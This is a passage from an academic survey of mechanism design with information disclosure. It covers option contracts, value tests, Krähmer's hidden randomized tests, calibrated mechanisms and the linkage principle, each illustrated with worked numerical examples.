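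Eső and Szentes wrote that their result still holds if the seller discloses only part of the "new information", or shock, for example by showing which part of a partition it belongs to. That is correct, but they also made the claim for partial disclosure of the seller's original signal, which in their model may be the value itself, and the claim is false in that case.

Which result applies depends on what the seller's test measures. In Li and Shi's oil-tract example, if the bidder's drilling cost is independent of the geology he tests, the geology is the shock. The seller should then allow the most informative test, provided Eső and Szentes's other assumptions hold. The same is true for a car buyer who knows everything about the car except its colour, if the seller can vary only how much he learns about the colour.

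If drilling cost and geology are related, a seller who wanted to blur the shock would need a drill that took the bidder's true cost as an input. The bidder would also have to trust the seller not to observe the cost he entered. Li and Shi consider this impractical and use orthogonal disclosure only to explain how their result differs from Eső and Szentes's.

A threshold test of the value does not always yield more than the hypothetical seller earns. In another of Li and Shi's examples, the cost is zero and the low type's value is uniform on [0,1]. If the high type's value is above 0.9 with probability 0.9, the best threshold test yields about 0.549 and the hypothetical seller earns about 0.582. If the types are more alike, and the high type's value is above 0.6 with probability 0.6, the test yields 0.507 and the hypothetical seller earns 0.500.

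The value test does better when types are similar. As types become more alike, the saving from the test shrinks only in proportion to the distance between them, while the hypothetical seller's advantage over full disclosure shrinks with the square of that distance.

### A continuum of types

It is also why Li and Shi's result still holds when types are continuous. In that case, under Eső and Szentes's conditions, a seller who uses full disclosure earns as much as the hypothetical seller, but one who uses a value test can still earn more.

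An example where the rent disappears shows the gap clearly. The seller's cost is 1/2, and the type θ is uniform between 1/2 and 1. A buyer of type θ has a value that is uniform between 1 − 1/θ and 1, so a higher type has a narrower range with a higher minimum. Under full disclosure, the best option contracts have a strike price of 1 − θ/2 and earn 7/96, or about 0.073, which is also what the hypothetical seller earns.

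Now suppose the seller tells every buyer whether his value exceeds 1/2 and charges 3/4. Whatever his type, a buyer who learns that it does has a value uniformly distributed between 1/2 and 1. He therefore estimates it at 3/4, pays that price and expects no surplus. They trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, so the seller earns the full surplus of 9/96, or about 0.094. The types still differ in how likely their values are to exceed 1/2, but this gives them no rent because they pay only when told that their value does.

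A value test also helps where some rent remains. In the earlier example of a buyer who thinks his value is uniform between v and 1, the best contract under full disclosure has a strike price of 1/3 and earns 14/27. If the seller instead tells him only whether his value exceeds 1/3 and charges 2/3 with no fee, she sells in the same cases, with probability 8/9, and earns (2/3)·(8/9) = 16/27.

The general proof starts from any menu of option contracts under full disclosure. The seller changes every type's contract, since each type has probability zero and changing only one would not be enough. If type θ had a strike price of p(θ), she now tells him only whether his value exceeds p(θ) and raises the strike price to p(θ) + δ. She adjusts the fees so that the lowest type's payoff stays the same and each type still prefers his own contract. Payoffs then rise more slowly with the type. Their slope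 falls by δ times the rate at which the chance of a value below the threshold declines as the type rises.

To ensure that each buyer still chooses the contract meant for their type, Li and Shi assume a stronger ranking of types than before. Among buyers whose values exceed a given level, those of a higher type must be less likely to have values only just above it. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the example with cost 1/2 violates it.

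In a version with two types, the most the seller can show the buyer is a noisy indicator of his value. Telling him only whether the indicator is above a threshold is still better for her than showing it in full. Li and Shi's argument requires that the high type be more likely to get a favourable reading, which is not true of the shock.

### What each type should learn

Li and Shi show that full disclosure is not optimal, but they do not find the best policy. Guo and colleagues find it for the case of two buyer types, assuming that the likelihood ratio λ(ω) = f_H(ω)/f_L(ω) rises with ω, so that a higher value is stronger evidence of a high type.

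Each contract in the model has a fee, a strike price and a test with two results, BUY and PASS. Two results are enough because the buyer can only buy or not buy. If a test had more, the seller could merge all the results that lead the buyer to buy into one, and all the others into a second. An honest buyer would do the same as before, and an imitator would have less information to exploit.

Under certain conditions, the best tests are nested intervals. The high type hears BUY whenever his value exceeds the seller's cost, so he buys exactly when trade is worthwhile. The low type hears BUY only if his value lies in a smaller interval, which begins strictly above the cost and may end below the highest value. The low type pays no advance fee, and his strike price equals his estimate of his value after hearing BUY. Guo and colleagues suggest that outsiders might detect such disclosure from the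 missing fee, since the low type would pay one under full disclosure.

It may seem odd to stop the low type from buying when his value is highest. To see why it can pay, suppose the seller adds a value ω to his BUY interval. For each low type with that value, she gains ω − c from the extra trade, where c is her cost. But the high type's rent changes too. An imitator who turns out to have value ω would now buy and gain ω − p, where p is the strike price. Adding ω also moves the low type's estimate after BUY, and the strike price moves with it. Let r be the high type's chance of hearing BUY under the low type's contract, divided by the low type's own chance. Taking both effects together, the seller should include ω if

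φ_L·(ω − c) ≥ φ_H·(ω − p)·(λ(ω) − r),

where φ_L and φ_H are the shares of the two types.

The right-hand side is positive at both ends of the interval. Near the bottom, both ω − p and λ(ω) − r are negative. Including these values lowers the strike price, which would benefit an imitator. Near the top, both are positive, because an imitator is especially likely to have such values and would gain a lot from buying. The seller always excludes values just above the cost because they bring almost no gain from trade. The highest values bring the largest gain, so she excludes them only if the likelihood ratio is high enough or high types are common enough.

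In an extreme case, she can do this without giving up any profit. Suppose the two types are equally likely, the cost is 1/2, and the low type's value is uniform on [0,1]. The high type's value is exactly 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise uniform on [0,1]. The seller tells the low type to buy if his value is at least 1/2 but less than 1, at a price of 3/4. She loses no sales, because the low type's value is exactly 1 with probability zero. A high type posing as the low type would hear BUY only when his value is uniform between 1/2 and 1. It would then average 3/4, so he would gain nothing at that price. If he heard PASS, his value would average 0.55 and he would not buy. The seller takes the full surplus of about 0.172. With threshold tests, she could get at most about 0.145.

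The same thing happens without a concentration of values at the top. Suppose the high type's value is uniform on [0,1], the low type's has density 2 − 2ω, the cost is again 1/2, and 8 buyers in 35 are of the low type. The seller should send the low type the signal BUY only if his value is between 5/8 and 13/16, and charge him 17/24. Her profit is then about 0.0999. If she could use only thresholds, she would do best not to serve the low type, and her profit would be about 0.0964.

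In the earlier example with distributions ω and ω², however, there is no reason to exclude the highest values. The high type's rent is twice the low type's chance of hearing BUY times the variance of the low type's value when he hears it. For any given chance of BUY, an interval reaching up to 1 has the highest average value and no more variance than any other set. The best policy is therefore a threshold of about 0.42 with a price of about 0.71, which earns 0.328, slightly more than a threshold of 1/2 does.

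Guo and colleagues prove the interval result for cases where an imitating high type is at least as likely to hear BUY as an honest low type. Otherwise, a higher strike price would hurt the low type more than the imitator. This holds if, for some positive number γ,

λ(ω) ≥ 1 + γ·(ω − c) for every ω.

A simpler sufficient condition is that λ is convex and the two densities cross at or below the seller's cost. Both tests are guaranteed to be thresholds if the likelihood ratio never exceeds φ_L/φ_H and its slope never exceeds one divided by the width of the range of values.

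These conditions are far from necessary. The example with ω and ω² satisfies none of them, because its densities cross at 1/2 and its cost is 1/4. The example with a quarter of high types at exactly 1 has nested intervals even though an imitator is less likely to hear BUY than an honest low type.

Other restrictions matter more. Guo and colleagues do not let the seller use lotteries over prices, and whether she could gain from them is an open question. They also do not let her choose the test by a secret random draw and make the contract depend on the draw, the method Krähmer uses to extract the full surplus. They conjecture that nested intervals remain optimal with more than two types, but have no proof.

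### When one policy is enough

A seller can often earn these profits while giving every buyer the same information. In the example with ω and ω², she can tell every buyer whether his value is below 1/4, between 1/4 and 1/2, or above 1/2, and keep the same two contracts. At a strike price of 3/4, neither type buys after the middle message, because his value is then at most 1/2. At a strike price of 1/4, both types buy after either of the upper messages. Each buyer makes the same purchases as under separate tests, whether or not he reported his type honestly, so profit is again 0.326.

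Guo and colleagues prove that this works whenever the low type's best test is a threshold. In Li and Shi's continuous example, the seller also needs only one test and one price. In these cases the seller gains by keeping buyers from learning their exact values, but gains nothing more by discriminating among them.

The seller needs separate tests when she wants to exclude the low type's highest values. In the example where the low type buys between 5/8 and 13/16, a common test for both contracts would also have to reveal whether a buyer's value exceeds 1/2. If a high type took the low type's contract and learned that his value was above 1/2 but outside the interval, he would estimate it at about 0.77 and buy at the price of 0.71. His gain from imitating the low type would rise from about 0.002 to 0.021. With separate tests, the PASS message also covers values below 1/2, so a high type who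 receives it estimates his value at only about 0.45 and does not buy.

Whether a seller gains from letting different buyers learn different amounts also depends on whether it can charge them different prices. In a 2019 draft, Guo and colleagues argued that a seller who must offer everyone the same terms gains nothing from tailoring what buyers learn. The published version limits this claim to cases where trade is certain to be worthwhile, and reports counterexamples in other cases.

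Tailored information can be valuable for a different reason if buyers disagree about what counts as good news. Yamashita and Zhu (2021), in *Type-contingent Information Disclosure*, study a seller who can make the price depend on the signal she discloses. The buyer's type is independent of the state, and he can refuse to buy after seeing the signal. If the types rank in the same order in every state, the seller should fully disclose the state to every type, under some regularity conditions. If the order reverses between states, she may do better by disclosing different information to different types.

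One of their examples has two equally likely states and two equally likely buyer types. The first type values the good at 2 in both states. The second values it at 3 in the good state and −3 in the bad one. With full disclosure, the seller earns 1.5. If she must give both types the same information, her best policy sometimes sends the favourable signal in the bad state and earns 1.6. With tailored disclosure, she sells to the first type at 2 without telling him anything, and reveals the state to the second type and charges him 3 when the state is good. This earns 1.75, the full surplus. The second type does not imitate the first because he would pay 2 without knowing the state, and the good is worth nothing to him on average.

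## The view that control of information lets the designer take the whole surplus

In the models so far, a buyer who takes a test knows which test it is. In Krähmer's *Information disclosure and full surplus extraction in mechanism design* (2020), the seller can hide this. The seller draws the test at random from a list the buyer knows, does not tell him which one she drew, and later compares his report with what that test could have shown him. In many cases this lets her take the full surplus, even though she sees neither the state nor the test result and the buyer has private information from the start.

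### A test the buyer cannot identify

Krähmer gives the example of a car dealer who secretly fits different tyres for different test drives. A customer who enjoys the drive cannot tell whether the car or the tyres made it enjoyable.

The buyer first learns his type. The seller then commits to a list of tests, the probability of each, and a contract, which the buyer accepts or refuses. If he accepts, she draws a test, and he alone sees the result and reports it. By then both sides can verify which test was drawn, and the terms of trade depend on that test and his report.

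Anyone who knows which test was used can infer the state from its result. In an early version of the paper, *Information disclosure and monopolistic screening* (Krähmer, 2017), the state is 0 or 1, and test number k adds k to it. A buyer who sees a 10 knows that either the state is 0 and the test was number 10, or the state is 1 and the test was number 9. If he reports 9, he is caught if the test was number 10, which can only produce 10 or 11. If he reports 11, he is caught if the test was number 9, which can only produce 9 or 10. Any other lie is always caught. A large enough fine for impossible reports therefore keeps him honest, and his report and the test number together reveal the state.

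This version needs infinitely many tests. In a later draft, *Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design With Information Disclosure*, Krähmer (2018) shows that finitely many are enough if the results wrap around like the hours on a clock. A higher score then no longer always means a better product, which Krähmer admits is hard to interpret as a taste experience.

### An example with two types and two states

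Suppose a good is worth 1 to the buyer if it fits him poorly and 2 if it fits him well, and costs the seller nothing. Half of all buyers are pessimists, who think a good fit has probability 1/4. The other half are optimists, who think it has probability 3/4. The full surplus is 1.5.

If the buyer knows which test he is taking, the seller can do no better than tell him nothing and charge 1.25. Optimists then keep a rent of 0.5. To reduce this rent, she would have to forgo some sales to pessimists when the fit is poor. Forgoing all of these sales would lose her 0.75 per pessimist and save her at most 0.5 per optimist.

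Now let her draw one of three tests with equal probability and keep her draw secret.

| Test | Score if the fit is poor | Score if the fit is good |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

A score of 1 means either a poor fit under test A or a good fit under test C. Since the tests are equally likely, the buyer learns nothing about the fit from this score or any other. He reports his score, and the contract sets his payment as follows.

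| Reported score | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays 1 | Fine of 3, no good | Pays 2 |
| 2 | Pays 2 | Pays 1 | Fine of 3, no good |
| 3 | Fine of 3, no good | Pays 2 | Pays 1 |

An honest buyer always gets the good and pays exactly what it is worth to him. Suppose an optimist sees a 1 and reports a 3. With probability 3/4 the test was C, and he pays 1 for a good worth 2. With probability 1/4 it was A, and he pays the fine. His expected gain from lying is 3/4 − 3/4 = 0, and a slightly larger fine would make it negative. Reporting a 2 is worse, because he then either pays 2 for a good worth 1 or pays the fine. Pessimists lose from either lie, and the same calculations apply after the other scores. The seller earns 1.5 without asking the buyer for his type.

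### When the seller can take everything

Krähmer assumes that both sides are risk-neutral and that every type gives every state some positive probability. Under these assumptions, the seller can take the full surplus if the buyer's value depends only on the state, so that his type affects only his beliefs. With continuous values, she can get as close to the full surplus as she likes by dividing the values into narrow intervals. Li and Shi's model satisfies the condition on the buyer's value. In the earlier example with value distributions ω and ω², the best policy with known tests earned 0.328, and hidden tests would earn nearly the full surplus of 0.352.

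If the type also affects the value, the seller can take the full surplus provided no type's beliefs are a weighted average of the others', as in Cremer and McLean. Doval and Smolin's demand example satisfies this condition. With the three tests above, the seller can learn demand from the buyer instead of observing it, and a fine of 2 is enough to keep both types honest. But an honest buyer who values the good at 1/2 loses 1 whenever demand is high and he has to pay 3/2. Honest buyers in the fit example never lose.

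The condition fails when the type is independent of the state, because all types then have the same beliefs. Hidden tests still give the seller the outcome she would get if the state were public, but she must leave the buyer the rent from his type. In Eső and Szentes's car example, she cannot earn more than the 1/3 she already gets from option contracts.

Krähmer also proves that whenever the condition fails, there are values for which no contract lets the seller take the full surplus, even if the test depends on the type the buyer reports. The exception is a test whose result also depends on the buyer's true type. For example, suppose a good has several attributes, and each buyer cares about only one. The seller asks which one and shows him information about that attribute alone. A buyer who names the wrong attribute learns nothing about his value or about which test he took, so he cannot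 be sure that his report will fit the test.

The demand example also requires the seller to know exactly what each type believes, because she sets the payments to match those beliefs. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) finds that full extraction fails if the designer is uncertain enough about those beliefs. In the fit example, the seller needs to know only how confident the most optimistic buyer is, to set a large enough fine.

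### Several buyers and correlated signals

With two or more buyers, the seller can compare their reports, and nobody has to know which test she used. Krähmer imagines a seller with many salesmen, all truthful, though some use more superlatives than others. She picks one at random to describe the product to both buyers. The salesmen are numbered by how much they exaggerate, and each buyer's state is 1 or 2. Salesman k adds k to the first buyer's state and k/2 to the second's. The two descriptions together identify the salesman and both states. A buyer who understates what he heard risks contradicting the other buyer's report, and both pay a fine if their reports are inconsistent.

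This method needs signals that are correlated across buyers, which Bergemann and Pesendorfer did not allow. For two bidders with values uniform on [0,1], the best of the independent-signal designs listed earlier earns 0.625. With correlated signals, the seller can get arbitrarily close to the full surplus of 0.667, even though each bidder learns only about his own value.

Zhu (2023), in *Private disclosure with multiple agents*, studies a designer who may be unable to use money, and proves that the designer can reach the state-contingent benchmark without seeing the state. Each agent learns nothing about the state from his own signal, but the designer can work it out by combining the signals.

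An earlier version, in Zhu's thesis, *Three essays on mechanism design, information design and collective decision-making* (2018), describes a blind tasting that works this way. Two consumers try the same two samples, which the seller has labelled A and B at random. They prefer the same sample in one state of the market and different samples in the other. Each consumer's favourite is equally likely to be labelled A or B in either state, so his own favourite label tells him nothing about the state. The seller learns the state by checking whether the two consumers' favourite labels match.

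With four or more agents, Zhu's designer can get honest reports without fines. Suppose each of four agents receives a number from 1 to 5, and the state determines whether the numbers go up by one or by two from each agent to the next, starting again at 1 after 5. The agents might receive 3, 4, 5, 1 in one state and 3, 5, 2, 4 in the other. If the third agent in the first state reports 2 instead of 5, the other three numbers still fit only steps of one. The designer ignores the report that doesn't fit, so the third agent gains nothing by lying.

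With three agents, the designer can detect a lie but cannot always tell who lied, so she threatens all of them with the worst outcome. With two, she may not detect the lie, and she has to use side-bets like Cremer and McLean's.

In the four-agent example, two agents who compare numbers can work out the state. Zhu gives a variant for N agents that still works if each agent knows up to N − 3 signals, including his own. But the designer does not need such a scheme in the regular settings where he loses nothing by disclosing the state.

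### Fines, mistakes and risk

In equilibrium nobody pays a fine, but buyers must be able to pay one for the threat to work. In the fit example, a buyer who thinks a good fit has probability g stays honest only if the fine is at least g/(1 − g). This minimum is 3 for the optimists and would be 99 for a buyer who was 99 percent sure of a good fit. No fine would be large enough to keep a buyer honest if he were certain of a good fit.

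Suppose buyers have only 2 to spend, so the fine cannot exceed 2. Optimists would then expect to gain 3/4 − 2/4 = 1/4 by lying in the hidden test. The seller can instead sell them the good outright for 1.5, which gives them the same gain, and keep the hidden test for the pessimists. She earns (1.5 + 1.25)/2 = 1.375, so she gets half of the improvement from 1.25 to 1.5. If the fine cannot exceed 1, this scheme earns no more than telling buyers nothing.

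Krähmer concedes that critics often call such mechanisms unrealistic because they ignore cash constraints and the buyer's right to withdraw. He leaves these limits out of the 2018 draft "to keep the analysis clean", and argues that using tests to monitor buyers is likely to help even where the limits rule out full extraction. The example with a fine of 2 supports this, but also shows that the benefit shrinks quickly as buyers have less money.

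Honest mistakes are a further cost. If a pessimist reports one of the two wrong scores one time in twenty, he expects to lose about 0.09, and he will refuse the contract unless the seller compensates him. Zhu's scheme tolerates mistakes better, because with enough agents the designer can ignore a limited number of faulty reports.

A hidden test sometimes works without fines. In an example from *Multi-Dimensional Screening with Endogenous Information Disclosure* (2025), a buyer values two products at 5 and 4 or at 9 and 10, with equal probability. Although he starts with no private information, the best ordinary disclosure policy earns the seller only 7 of the full surplus of 7.5. Under that policy, the seller tells him nothing and sells him the second product.

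Suppose the seller instead tosses a coin to choose between two tests. One shows green for the high values and red for the low ones, and the other does the reverse. She sells him the first product for 5 if his report implies low values, and the second for 10 if it implies high ones. If he lies when his values are high, he gets a product worth 9 for 5 and gains 4. If he lies when they are low, he pays 10 for a product worth 4 and loses 6. He cannot tell which case he is in, so he reports honestly, and the seller earns 7.5.

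*Perfect Robust Implementation by Private Information Design* (Ivanov, 2023) develops this idea for continuous values and risk-averse buyers. In an office version, a survey asks employees to rate either a department's effectiveness or its ineffectiveness from 0 to 100. A manager who passes on the scores without knowing which question was asked cannot tell which way to distort them.

Suppose a buyer's value v is uniform on [0,1]. The seller can choose with equal probability between a test that shows him v and one that shows him 1 − v. She then charges him the value that his report implies. If he sees s and reports m, he gains s − m under one test and loses the same amount under the other. A risk-neutral buyer is therefore indifferent between reports, and a risk-averse one strictly prefers to report truthfully. The price never exceeds 1, but the buyer must buy at whatever price results.

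Risk aversion makes the hidden test more useful here, because a buyer who knows only that his value exceeds the seller's cost will pay less than the average of that value. Ivanov's result requires the buyer's type to affect his attitude to risk but not his willingness to pay. It does not help in the demand example, where even an honest buyer may lose 1 and a risk-averse buyer would reject the contract.

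### Whether a buyer would trust the test

The seller has a strong motive to lie about which test she used. In the fit example, suppose she used test A but claims she used test C. An honest buyer who scored 1 then pays 2 instead of 1. An honest buyer who scored 2 appears to be lying and pays a fine of 3 instead of a price of 2. If the seller keeps the fine, she gains 1 in either case.

Krähmer first proposes having a disinterested third party draw the test and reveal it after the buyer reports. Alternatively, the seller and the buyer can report at the same time, and both pay a fine to an outsider if their reports conflict. In the example, giving the buyer's fine to an outsider is enough by itself to keep the seller honest, because claiming C would earn her an extra 1 half the time and lose her a sale at 2 the other half.

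These safeguards work only if the outsider does not share the fines with the seller. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (2025), which studies auctions where the seller has imperfect predictions of bidders' values, is more sceptical of secrecy. It has the seller disclose her signals, which costs her some revenue but rules out mechanisms that bidders would not find credible.

The version with salesmen avoids part of the problem, because the contract depends only on what the buyers report. The seller still has to convince them that her draw is random. If buyers in the fit example believed that she always used test A, those with a good fit would report a score of 1 and pay only 1.

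## Whether agents come to learn the state from the mechanism itself

State-contingent contracts and hidden tests work only while there is something the buyer doesn't know, and he may learn it if he uses the same mechanism many times. An advertiser who enters the same auction every day sees when it wins and what it pays. In Doval and Smolin's demand example, a buyer who has paid 3/2 for the good once knows that demand is high and that he will face the same price next time, so he does not come back.

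### Calibrated mechanisms

Doval and Smolin study what a designer can achieve once agents have learned everything they can from the mechanism. In their model, the state never changes. The designer knows it and also draws a random number once, at the start. The state and the draw determine the terms, which specify the buyer's chance of getting the good and his payment for each report he could make. A buyer who tries every report often enough learns these terms but may not learn the state, because the designer may offer the same terms in several states.

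A mechanism is calibrated if it still works when the buyer knows the terms before he reports. Suppose that under terms s, a buyer who reports θ gets the good with probability q_s(θ) and pays t_s(θ). Let v_s(θ) be the expected value of the good to type θ once he knows the terms and has worked out what they imply about the state. Then, for all terms s that can occur and all types θ and θ′,

v_s(θ)·q_s(θ) − t_s(θ) ≥ v_s(θ)·q_s(θ′) − t_s(θ′), and
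v_s(θ)·q_s(θ) − t_s(θ) ≥ 0.

These constraints must hold for each of the possible terms here, whereas in the state-contingent benchmark they need to hold only on average over them. The more the terms vary with the state, the more the buyer learns and the more constraints the designer faces.

With a single buyer, the same conditions describe a designer who must disclose how her mechanism treats people. Doval and Smolin note that some online marketplaces tell sellers how likely a sale is at each price, and some transport companies tell passengers how likely an upgrade is at each bid. A passenger with this information knows his terms but may not know the reasons for them.

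### Two-stage mechanisms

For a single buyer, Doval and Smolin prove that calibrated mechanisms achieve exactly the same outcomes as a simpler class, which they call two-stage mechanisms. In these mechanisms, the designer first discloses information about the state in the same way to every type. She then offers terms that depend on this disclosure but not on the state itself.

One half of the proof treats the terms as a signal. Once the buyer knows the terms, he has a belief about the state, and he learns nothing more about it from the outcomes he sees. The designer could get the same result by announcing that belief and then offering those terms. The other half starts from a two-stage mechanism. The designer can use her one random draw to choose among the announcements she would have made, and put the corresponding terms into effect without announcing anything.

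To find the best calibrated mechanism when there are two states, let μ be the probability of one of them, and let W(μ) be the highest expected profit at that probability from a mechanism that ignores the state. A disclosure policy splits the prior belief into several possible beliefs that average back to it, and the designer earns the corresponding average of W. The most she can earn is therefore the height, at the prior, of the smallest concave curve on or above W. Economists call constructing this curve concavification, and Myerson's ironing applies the same operation to the revenue curve. The designer never needs more possible beliefs than there are states.

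In the demand example, let μ be the probability of high demand. The seller can charge 1/2 and always sell, or charge 1 and sell with probability (1 + μ)/3, so her best expected revenue W(μ) is the larger of 1/2 and (1 + μ)/3. The smallest concave curve on or above W is the straight line from 1/2 at μ = 0 to 2/3 at μ = 1. At the prior of 1/2, this line equals 7/12, which the seller earns by revealing demand and charging 1/2 when it is low and 1 when it is high.

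### Two kinds of good and three types of buyer

Partial disclosure is best in the earlier example, where the good is equally likely to be of kind L or R. The three equally likely buyer types value an L good at 1, 2 and 3, and an R good at 2, 2 and 1, respectively. If they believe the good is R with probability μ, their expected values are 1 + μ, 2 and 3 − 2μ. A posted price is optimal among terms that do not depend on the kind.

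| Probability of R | Best price | Who buys | Revenue W(μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 2 | Second and third types | 4/3 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 1 + μ | Everyone | 1 + μ |
| 2/3 to 7/8 | 3 − 2μ | Everyone | 3 − 2μ |
| 7/8 to 1 | 1 + μ | First and second types | 2(1 + μ)/3 |

Full disclosure earns 4/3, since W(0) = W(1) = 4/3. Disclosing nothing earns W(1/2) = 3/2. Revenue peaks at 5/3 when μ = 2/3, because the first and third types then estimate their values at 5/3 and the second type's estimate of 2 is not much higher.

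The seller cannot always induce that belief, because R has a probability of only 1/2 and beliefs must average back to the prior. She can induce it three-quarters of the time if the buyer is otherwise certain that the good is L. This earns

(3/4)·(5/3) + (1/4)·(4/3) = 19/12,

which is the height of the concave curve at 1/2 and therefore the best she can do.

To carry this out, the seller tosses a coin once, before the first sale. If the good is L and the coin lands heads, she charges 2 from then on. Otherwise she charges 5/3. A buyer who sees a price of 2 knows that the good is L. A buyer who sees 5/3 believes it is R with probability 2/3, and his belief stays the same however often he returns. If the seller tossed the coin again every day, a buyer facing an L good would eventually see both prices and learn that the good is L.

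The seller's revenue is 1/4 less than the full surplus of 11/6. One third of the shortfall is the second type's rent when the price is 5/3, and another third is the third type's rent when the price is 2. The remaining third is surplus lost because the first type refuses to buy at a price of 2.

The menu that earns 5/3 in the state-contingent benchmark fails once the buyer knows whether the good is R or L. If it is R, every type chooses to pay 1 and receive the good only if it is R. If it is L, the first type refuses to pay 1 for nothing. Changing when the buyer pays does not help. The seller can charge at most 1 if she sells R goods to every type, and at most 2 if she sells L goods to the second and third types, so serving the same buyers would earn her only 7/6.

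### Why the ranking of types matters

Pooling helps in this example because the type with the highest value for L has the lowest value for R. Averaging over L and R brings the buyers' estimates closer together, which reduces information rent.

Doval and Smolin prove that full disclosure is best when types are independent of the state and a higher type values the good more in every state. Under any belief, the seller can implement an allocation exactly when higher types get at least as much of the good as lower ones. If she pools some states and uses one allocation for all of them, she could instead reveal the state, keep that allocation, and adjust only the payments. Her expected profit would not change, because the gain from trade and the rent are both averages over states. She could then improve the allocation separately in each state. In terms of the recipe, W is convex, so splitting beliefs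 never hurts her.

This argument doesn't require regularity, and it holds whether the designer wants profit, efficiency or something else. But it assumes that either the designer does not randomise the allocation or the buyer's payoff is linear in the amount he gets.

Full disclosure is also best when the state does not affect what the outcome is worth to agents, a case economists call private values. This holds even if there are several agents and their types depend on the state. An agent who knows his terms has no other reason to care about the state, so pooling states relaxes none of his constraints. In each state, the designer can do no better than the best mechanism for agents who know that state. This rules out Cremer and McLean's bets, which work only if agents accept the terms before they know whether they will win.

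When the ranking of types flips between states, there may be a belief at which all types value the good equally. Doval and Smolin analyse a buyer who values the good at θ in one state and at c − bθ in the other, where b is positive. If the first state has probability b/(1 + b), the buyer's expected value for the good doesn't depend on his type. W is convex on either side of this belief, so the designer needs to consider only three beliefs: certainty of the first state, certainty of the second, and the belief at which all types agree.

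For example, suppose the buyer's value is θ in the first state and 1 − θ in the second, where θ is uniform on [0,1], and the good costs the seller nothing. If the states are equally likely, a seller who discloses nothing can charge 1/2 and take the full surplus, while full disclosure would earn her 1/4. If the first state has probability 3/4, her best policy is to reveal it two-thirds of the time when it occurs and disclose nothing otherwise, which leaves the buyer believing that the states are equally likely. This earns her 0.375, compared with about 0.281 if she never discloses anything.

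Pooling can also be wasteful, since a buyer who doesn't know the state may buy a good worth less than it costs to supply. If the states are equally likely, profits are the same as in the first uniform example, so full disclosure earns more than silence when the supply cost is between about 0.41 and 1.

### The linkage principle

Before Doval and Smolin, several papers studied sellers who first publish information and then choose terms that depend only on what they have published. This setup was an assumption about what sellers can do, and Doval and Smolin's equivalence gives a reason for it when a single buyer uses the same mechanism repeatedly.

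Most of this work starts from Milgrom and Weber's linkage principle, under which a seller in a standard auction gains on average by committing to publish what she knows. The principle applies when the bidders' private signals and the seller's information are all affiliated, which means roughly that a high value of one makes high values of the others more likely. *The Value of Public Information in Monopoly* (Ottaviani and Prat, 2001) extends the principle to a seller who faces a single buyer and can change her whole price list after publishing.

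Suppose a good is equally likely to be worth 1 or 2. The buyer privately sees a signal that is right with probability 3/4. He estimates the value at 1.25 after a low signal and 1.75 after a high one. The seller earns the most by charging 1.25, at which price she always sells. Now suppose the seller publishes a second signal, equally accurate and with independent errors. A buyer whose own signal was low then estimates the value at 1.5 if the public signal is high and 1.1 if it is low. The seller charges these prices, still always sells, and earns 1.30 on average.

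A buyer with a low private signal expects to pay 1.25 on average, as before. A buyer with a high private signal thinks the public signal will probably be high too, so he expects to pay 1.35, and publishing the signal reduces his rent by 0.1. In the general proof, the seller likewise keeps selling each type the same quantity, and each type's price depends on what lower types would pay. Affiliation makes higher types expect more favourable public news than lower types do, so on average they pay more. The seller can raise her profit further by adjusting the quantities to the news. Partial disclosure does no better, since the same argument applies to whatever she has not yet published.

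The result can fail without affiliation. In one of Ottaviani and Prat's examples, a good is equally likely to be worth 10, 11 or 12, and the buyer knows only whether it is worth 12. The seller charges 10.5 and always sells. If she publishes whether the value is 11, she can charge 11 when it is. When it is not, the buyer knows whether the value is 10 or 12, and she has to charge 10 to keep selling in both cases. Her expected revenue falls to about 10.33. The signal is neither good nor bad news about the value, so it sharpens the buyer's private information without raising the price he expects to pay. Affiliation is sufficient but not necessary, and publishing a signal of this kind sometimes raises profit.

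Publishing can also reduce the total gain from trade. Suppose the buyer knows his value, which is 2 with probability 0.9, and 3 or 10 with probability 0.05 each. A seller without information charges 2 and always sells. If she publishes whether the value exceeds 2, she charges 10 when it does, and a buyer who values the good at 3 does not buy. Her revenue rises from 2 to 2.3.

Ottaviani and Prat also consider a seller who sees the signal herself but cannot prove what it was. In equilibrium, the buyer correctly infers part of the seller's information from the menu she offers. The seller would do at least as well if she committed to publish that part and ignore the rest. If the signals are affiliated, she would do even better by committing to publish everything.

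This conclusion depends on the buyer reading the menu before he chooses. Ottaviani and Prat give an example in which the value of one unit is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The buyer knows whether it is 1, and the seller knows whether it is 3. If she publishes what she knows, she earns 5/3. If both instead report at the same time, she can charge the buyer exactly the value their reports imply. If he says the value is 1 while she says it is 3, he must take two units for 50, and supplying the second unit costs her 100. This threat makes both report truthfully, and the seller earns 2, the full surplus. As with Krähmer's hidden tests, the buyer commits before he knows his terms.

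The linkage principle has other limits. According to Ottaviani and Prat, Perry and Reny showed in 1999 that it fails in some auctions where each bidder wants several units, and Moscarini and Ottaviani found that it fails when sellers compete for a buyer who privately knows the relative value of their goods.

### Flexibility and implementability

Yamashita (2018), in *Optimal Public Information Disclosure by Mechanism Designer*, explains such results through two opposing effects. Publishing more lets the designer adapt her mechanism more closely to the state, which he calls the flexibility effect. But agents' constraints must then hold for each piece of news and not only on average, which may reduce the set of allocations she can implement. Without this implementability effect, full disclosure is best. Yamashita shows that this explains both Ottaviani and Prat's result and the benchmark in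 which Eső and Szentes's seller can see the shock, although the original arguments look quite different.

Doval and Smolin credit Szabadi (2018), in *Essays in Microeconomic Theory*, and Yamashita with showing that full public disclosure is best when payoffs are linear and types rank in the same order in every state. Szabadi also observed that full disclosure may not be best when the order changes from state to state.

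A limit on payments can make full disclosure fail even when the order never changes. An earlier version of the paper (Yamashita, 2016) considers a mediator who wants to maximise the gains from trade between a buyer and a seller but cannot subsidise the trade. The seller's cost is v₁ and the buyer's value is v₂ + θ, where v₁ and v₂ are private and uniform on [0,1].

Suppose θ is equally likely to be 2/3 or 4/3. If nobody learns θ, the buyer's estimate is always at least 1 and the seller's cost is at most 1, so they always trade at a price of 1, for an average gain of 1. If the mediator publishes θ, they still always trade at that price when θ is 4/3. When θ is 2/3, no single price is acceptable to every pair, and the best unsubsidised mechanism gives an average gain of about 0.638 out of a possible 0.673. The overall average gain falls to about 0.985. When the distribution of θ is continuous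 and extends on both sides of 1, Yamashita finds that the mediator should publish θ if it is below a cut-off and otherwise reveal only that it is above the cut-off.

### When learning costs the designer nothing

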